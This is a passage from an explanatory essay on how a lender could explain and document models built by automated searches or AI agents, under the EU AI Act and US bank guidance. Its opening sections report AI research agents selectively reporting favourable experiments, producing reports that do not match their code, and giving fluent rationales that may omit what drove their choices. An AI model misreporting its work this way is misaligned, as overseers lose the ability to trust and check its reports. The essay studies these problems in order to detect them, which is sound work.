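A complete log makes misleading reports easier to catch. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. An AI auditor that saw only the papers detected flawed work with 51% accuracy, about chance level. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy was 74%. One flaw was that both systems tended to report experiments with good test scores, even if the training or validation results were weak. A reader cannot detect this from a paper that leaves out the other experiments.

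If the lender's agent chose its model this way, the accuracy it reported would be too high. As with any search, the lender should test the chosen model on loans the agent hasn't used. Because an agent can open files, the lender has to store those loans where the agent can't access them.

Such logs are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems that others can run and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Even a complete log can take a long time to read. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), independent evaluators of one system, the AI Scientist, spent hours tracing its code and logs to find out what it had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as the original research.

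One remedy is to link each claim to the files that support it, as *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested a similar approach by having AI auditors check 50 claims from each of three systems. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured record than with the other systems' logs. However, each system made different claims, so DiscoveryAgent's may have been easier to check.

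### Reruns and ablations

Rerunning an agent's code shows whether it produces the reported numbers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, tried to check 188 projects by AI agents, each of which should have included a report and code. They could not check 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. They reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the other 96.

For eight of those 33, the report did not match the code. Of all 96 projects, 28 had such a mismatch. The most common kind was a method that worked differently from its description, followed by test answers leaking into training. One report credited a lower error to a particular way of adding information to the data, but the code added it differently. A successful rerun would confirm the lower error but would not reveal that the explanation was false.

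An ablation can test the explanation. Suppose the lender's agent reports that a special layer for missed payments raised accuracy from 86% to 88%. The engineer trains the network ten times with the layer and ten times without it, starting from different random weights, and gets averages of 87.1% and 87.0%. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of half a point, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.2 points between the averages. The layer probably made little or no difference, and the two-point gain the agent reported was mostly luck. The same test could also expose mechanisms that do little, like those the agents described at length in Epoch's experiment.

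Ablation explains why the model works but not why the agent chose it. The lender can investigate the choice the way Karvonen and colleagues investigated Gemma's mistake, if the log preserves everything the agent had read before making it. Suppose the agent abandoned points scores early on, and the lender suspects that the words "maximise accuracy" in its instructions to the agent were responsible. An engineer can restart the agent just before that decision, 30 times with those words and 30 times without them. If the agent abandons points scores 26 times with the words and 3 times without them, the words had a large effect on the choice, whatever reason the agent gave in its report.

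## Can the law demand that automated model construction be explainable?

European law already requires some explanation of how high-risk AI systems are built. Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops such a system must write technical documentation before anyone uses it. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. Companies have until December 2027 to comply. The European Commission's online *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain at a minimum, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

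The hypothetical lender's network has four layers only because a search program tried several depths and four scored best. The lender therefore has to work out whether that score counts as a rationale and, if it doesn't, who can supply one.

### What belongs in the file

The lender must describe how it developed the network, including how it used any outside tools, such as a search program it bought. It must state what it designed the system to optimise for, explain why its measure of performance is appropriate, and describe how it selected and cleaned its data. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Annex IV does not exempt choices made by software from these requirements.

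The file is for regulators and certifiers rather than refused applicants. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* treats it as documentation of the whole model, prepared in advance, so it would not explain one applicant's 11% figure.

The European standards body ETSI notes in its *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025) that the Act lists what to document but gives no technical details on how. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is more specific. Its non-binding *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) tells developers to describe how they selected the model, list the experiments they ran, and say how those experiments affected the choice. If the lender followed it, it would come close to handing over the search record.

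AESIA also tells developers to describe the importance of every parameter. Its example, a system that controls an insulin pump, uses "parameters" for inputs such as pulse and blood sugar. In that sense, the lender could at least estimate the importance of its 200 facts. If the word instead means the numbers that training adjusts, nobody could describe the importance of each of the 3,205,001 in the lender's model.

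Little legal or standards work addresses automated model construction specifically. One exception is *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a business doctoral thesis on AutoML in hiring, another high-risk use. Narayanan examined four code libraries and four tools for people who do not program. The tools often did not record actions that affected fairness, and most gave users no meaningful way to override such decisions. An employer could therefore be legally required to document a step that its software did not record.

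### Who supplies the rationale?

The duty falls on the lender, who may not have all the relevant knowledge. The company that sold the search program knows why it tries certain learning rates by default, while the lender's engineer knows why she chose the search space, the objective and the old loans. If an AI agent built the model, it can write a fluent reason for any choice, but that reason may leave out what influenced the choice.

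Teichmann (2026) argues that the Act should assign duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, so that developers of foundation models are responsible for what happens at their stage. Under the same principle, the vendor would have to explain how its search program works, and the lender would have to explain why it gave the program those loans and that objective.

A score can be an adequate rationale for a minor setting if the lender also states its assumptions. The lender's file might read: "We used four layers because they gave the highest accuracy on 5,000 held-out loans. We assumed that these loans resemble future applications." A supervisor can check the first sentence against the search record and challenge the second. A score would not justify the choice of a deep network if the engineer had let the program try only deep networks.

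### The model behind the agent

The Act has a parallel list for general-purpose models, such as the language model an agent runs on. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires documentation of the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It leaves out Annex IV's reference to the people the developer intends the system to be used on.

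This documentation would not help the lender much, because it covers how a developer designed the language model, not why an agent running on that model gave the lender's network four layers. The lender has to record that reason in its own file.

American bank guidance has a similar gap. SR 26-2 covers the lender's network but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover the agent that may have built the network. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators still expect a bank to assess and document a covered model's "key modeling choices", whoever made them. A validator would therefore have to assess those choices without guidance on how to evaluate the agent that made them.

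A regulator could be more specific and ask for a complete record of the search, a justification of the lender's inputs to it, tests of which choices mattered, or a reason for every choice.

### A complete search record

The lender's record would have a row for every candidate model, with its settings, code and data versions, random seed, score, and whether the program stopped it early. It would also list every time somebody restarted the search or changed the objective.

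A thousand rows take almost no space to store, and even 1,000 trained networks would need only about 13 gigabytes. The old loan records are harder to keep because they are personal data, and privacy law limits how long a company may store them. The lender may have to delete some of them and keep only a description, and then nobody could repeat the search exactly.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates for the Act's documentation that include training configurations and hyperparameters. It recommends leaving each version unedited so that people can reconstruct past results. That would stop a lender from rewriting its account of the search after a complaint.

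The record matters because the winner's score means little unless the supervisor knows how many candidates competed. Suppose the program tries 1,000 networks that are all exactly 86% accurate in the long run. It scores each one with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points, which is about what 5,000 held-out loans would give. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above zero:

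overstatement = 3.24 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 points

The lender would then report about 87.6% for a network that is 86% accurate.

| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The actual overstatement would be smaller because real candidates share many of their mistakes. If three-quarters of the variance in the errors were common to all candidates, the overstatement for 1,000 candidates would fall to 0.8 points.

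Suppose a rule let lenders use a network only if it beat a readable model by, say, half a point. A lender could compare the best of 1,000 networks with a single points score, and the network would probably pass even if it were no better. Testing both on fresh loans solves this, but only if the lender does it once. If the lender dislikes the result, searches again and retests on the same loans, those loans gradually become part of the search. A complete record would show how often the lender had done this.

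The winning candidate may still be the best one even if its score is inflated. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often a search discards a better candidate that it had earlier ranked first. They reanalysed seven large collections of search records, leaving out searches that had barely improved on their first candidate. In about 60% of the rest, the final winner did best on separate test data among all the candidates that had ranked first at some point in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the first candidate tried.

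The rates varied widely between collections, so a lender cannot assume that its risk is 10%. According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), researchers have not agreed on a remedy. A law should therefore require the record and a test on unused data, and let the lender choose the search method.

### A justified search space, objective and data

The engineer makes these choices before the search starts, so she can give reasons for them. Part of the lender's file might read:

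> We searched networks of one to eight layers and points scores of up to ten items. We included loans from 2008 to 2010 because many borrowers lost their jobs in those years. We refuse applicants above an 8% risk of default because we lose about £5,000 on a default and earn about £435 on a repaid loan.

The figures are consistent, since at an 8% risk the expected loss and the expected profit are both about £400. An outsider can still object that the calculation leaves out the harm to applicants who would have repaid but are refused a loan. That objection is to the lender's aim, and nobody could raise it from a table of learning rates.

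AESIA gives an example of such a choice in a system that awards public aid. The developer sees a risk of wrongly excluding a family in need, so it accepts slightly more mistaken awards and documents the trade-off.

Writing a justification takes little effort and gives supervisors something to challenge. It is most useful if the lender files it before the search, without yet knowing which choices will produce a convenient result. Filing in advance is harder with an agent that can rewrite its own code, because the agent may change the search space during the search. The lender could fix the objective, the data and the permitted kinds of model beforehand, and require the agent to stop and ask before departing from them.

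### Tests of which choices mattered

The lender can use ablation to measure how much a choice mattered. Suppose the search tuned six settings. The engineer resets one setting at a time to its default, then trains the six altered versions and the winning version five times each. That makes 35 runs, far fewer than the original search needed. For a model like Nubank's, which takes a week to train, 35 runs one after another would take eight months, so a supervisor might accept tests on a smaller version.

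These tests should measure more than accuracy. Suppose an agent deleted the records of all past applicants with a missing income before training. When the engineer restores the records and retrains the network, accuracy changes by only 0.1 points, but the network's refusal rate for self-employed applicants falls from 28% to 20%. A chart ranking the agent's choices by their effect on accuracy would put the deletion near the bottom, although it affected self-employed applicants more than any other choice the agent made.

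The lender would record both results in the file and explain what it did about them. Tests like this could also help decide which design choices are "key" under Annex IV. A sensible rule would count a choice as key if reversing it noticeably changes the model's accuracy, its refusal rate for some group, or many individual decisions. Without such a rule, companies could spend effort justifying choices that made no difference.

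The tests still do not explain why a choice had its effect. The engineer might suspect that self-employed people often leave the income box empty, but she would have to examine the data to find out.

### A reason for every choice

Suppose the program gave a layer 1,000 units when 950 would have done equally well. The lender could truthfully record in its file only that 1,000 scored highest of the sizes the program tried, and that there is no evidence 950 would be worse. Repeating that for hundreds of settings would make the important choices hard to find.

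A lender should be free to write "chosen by search, no known reason" for a setting, provided that it has tested whether the choice matters. A regulator who rejected this answer would get worse ones, because a language model could easily write a plausible paragraph about each setting, and nobody could check most of them without running more tests. The law does not require a reason for every setting, since Annex IV asks for a rationale only for key choices.

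### Making readability part of the search

A regulator could also reduce the need for explanation by limiting what a search may produce. The simplest way is to restrict the search to readable models, such as points scores of up to ten items, which an inspector can verify by looking at them. This restriction sacrifices whatever accuracy a more complicated model would have added. The loss was negligible for predicting arrests in Florida but can be larger in credit.

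Alternatively, the search can optimise accuracy and simplicity together. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes work that Christoph Molnar and colleagues first released in 2019. They searched across several kinds of model to minimise prediction error, the number of inputs, the complexity of each input's own effect, and the strength of interactions between inputs.

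They define interaction strength as the share of the variation in a model's outputs that separate effects cannot explain. Take the two-input credit model used earlier to illustrate Shapley values, with its four scores of 600, 640, 570 and 590. The best separate effects are 30 points for the applicant's income and −40 for her debt. They give 605, 635, 565 and 595, so each is wrong by five points:

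interaction strength = 5² / variance of the four scores = 25 / 650 ≈ 4%

A person who treated income and debt as separate effects would therefore understand this model quite well.

A search with several objectives usually has no single winner. It discards any candidate that another one matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The lender's search might leave it with these:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Inputs | Interacting pairs | Result |
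|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.0% | 200 | 3,000 | Kept |
| B | 87.6% | 40 | 25 | Kept |
| C | 86.5% | 12 | 0 | Kept |
| D | 86.2% | 15 | 4 | Discarded, because C is better on every measure |

A person then has to choose among A, B and C, and can explain the choice. For example, "We gave up 0.4 points of accuracy to reduce 200 inputs to 40" is the kind of rationale that Annex IV requires, and a search for accuracy alone would not have produced it.

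*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) tested this approach with boosted trees on 20 public datasets. The search scored each model on its accuracy and on how many inputs it used, how many pairs of inputs interacted, and how many inputs had an effect that could change direction. The last count matters in lending, where companies often require, for example, that more missed payments never improve a score. Such a constraint could also prevent a model from favouring a larger loan, as the German credit model did.

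Their most accurate models performed about as well as boosted trees tuned for accuracy alone, but used fewer inputs and interactions. In 40% of runs, the search found a model at least as good as those boosted trees on all four measures and better on at least one. In 46% of runs, it found a model that met the same standard against explainable boosting machines, which are readable additive models.

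The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Schneider and colleagues assumed that the effect of every input in an additive model could change direction, because the software could not guarantee otherwise. The scoring could therefore rank an additive model, which a doctor can read curve by curve, below a large collection of trees that nobody can read directly. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low counts may still be complex, and that experts must check whether its structure makes sense.

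A lender could also game the counts by combining 200 facts into one "credit quality index" before the search and then reporting a model with a single input. A rule based on these measures would have to count the original facts.

A lender that uses a readable model still needs a record of the search that produced it, because many different points scores may predict default equally well. Someone has to explain why the lender chose the one that counts time in a job against applicants.

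### Do human designers explain themselves any better?

People also build models by trial and error. Schneider and colleagues describe the usual practice as trying various algorithms, inspecting the results and choosing a model that suits the user's preferences. The Federal Reserve and the other American bank regulators acknowledge that model development involves "significant subjectivity". An engineer who settled on four layers after trying three and five might later write that four "captures the complexity of consumer credit", which would be no better than a reason invented by an agent.

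It would be unfair to require software to give a reason for every setting when nobody requires this of people. But people sometimes have reasons that no score could provide. In AESIA's insulin-pump example, the designers leave out blood oxygen because it is hard to measure accurately, so a later engineer will know to reconsider the choice if a better sensor becomes available. She would not know this if the only reason given were that leaving it out scored highest.

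Automation also makes it fair to require fuller records of a model search than of an engineer's work, without requiring more reasons for the choices made. An engineer might try ten models and forget half of them, whereas a program can try 1,000 and log them all with no extra effort. Trying more models makes it more likely that the best one scored well by luck, and a complete log makes this easier to correct for.

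### Does the process matter if the model works?

Suppose two lenders have networks with identical weights, one designed by an automated search and the other by an engineer. The networks would give the same estimate for any applicant, so it may seem pointless to regulate them differently. On this view, which resembles London's argument about medicine, the law should test the finished model and ignore how it was built.

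This is right about how the networks treat applicants but not about the evidence that they work well. If the first lender picked its network from 1,000 candidates and the second tried only one, the same score on the held-out loans is weaker evidence for the first network. Thorough tests on new data would remove that difference, but a lender cannot test its network on the applicants it refuses.

A dishonest company can also choose, from several accurate models, one that gives a convenient explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, showed how to search for such a model. For each of 23 public datasets, they used SHAP to find the most important input to an ordinary model. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but for which SHAP ranked that input below the top three.

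Their search found one within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets. It took about two minutes on one set of credit data and 55 minutes on another. The trick depends on other inputs containing similar information. For example, a lender that wanted to hide its reliance on age might find an equally accurate model that relied on the length of a person's credit history. Even in longer searches, Sharma and colleagues found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 inputs they targeted.

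No test of the finished model would expose this, since the model is accurate, the SHAP chart may describe it correctly, and the deception is in hiding the other models. Sharma and colleagues present no real cases, but they suggest that an auditor could run her own search and check whether the reported importance of age is unusual among accurate models. They also think having companies register their plans in advance could help, as long as the plans covered the full range of models and settings.

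Even when a lender searches in good faith, fairer alternatives to its chosen network can stay hidden. Suppose that network refuses 20% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men. Testing it reveals the gap, but not that 60 other candidates were within 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy and had gaps below three points. A regulator who knew about them could reasonably ask why the lender did not use one. The lender could answer only if it had kept the candidates. It should also confirm the smaller gaps on new data, since some will be due to luck.

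The history of the search also helps a regulator decide who is to blame. If the network fails in a recession because the lender trained it only on boom-year loans, someone either chose those loans or let a program choose them. Annex IV requires signed test reports, but the signatures might identify only the person who ran the final test. A regulator should also require a named person to sign the choice of data and objective before the search begins. That person would then be answerable for using only boom-year loans, even if an agent had suggested it.
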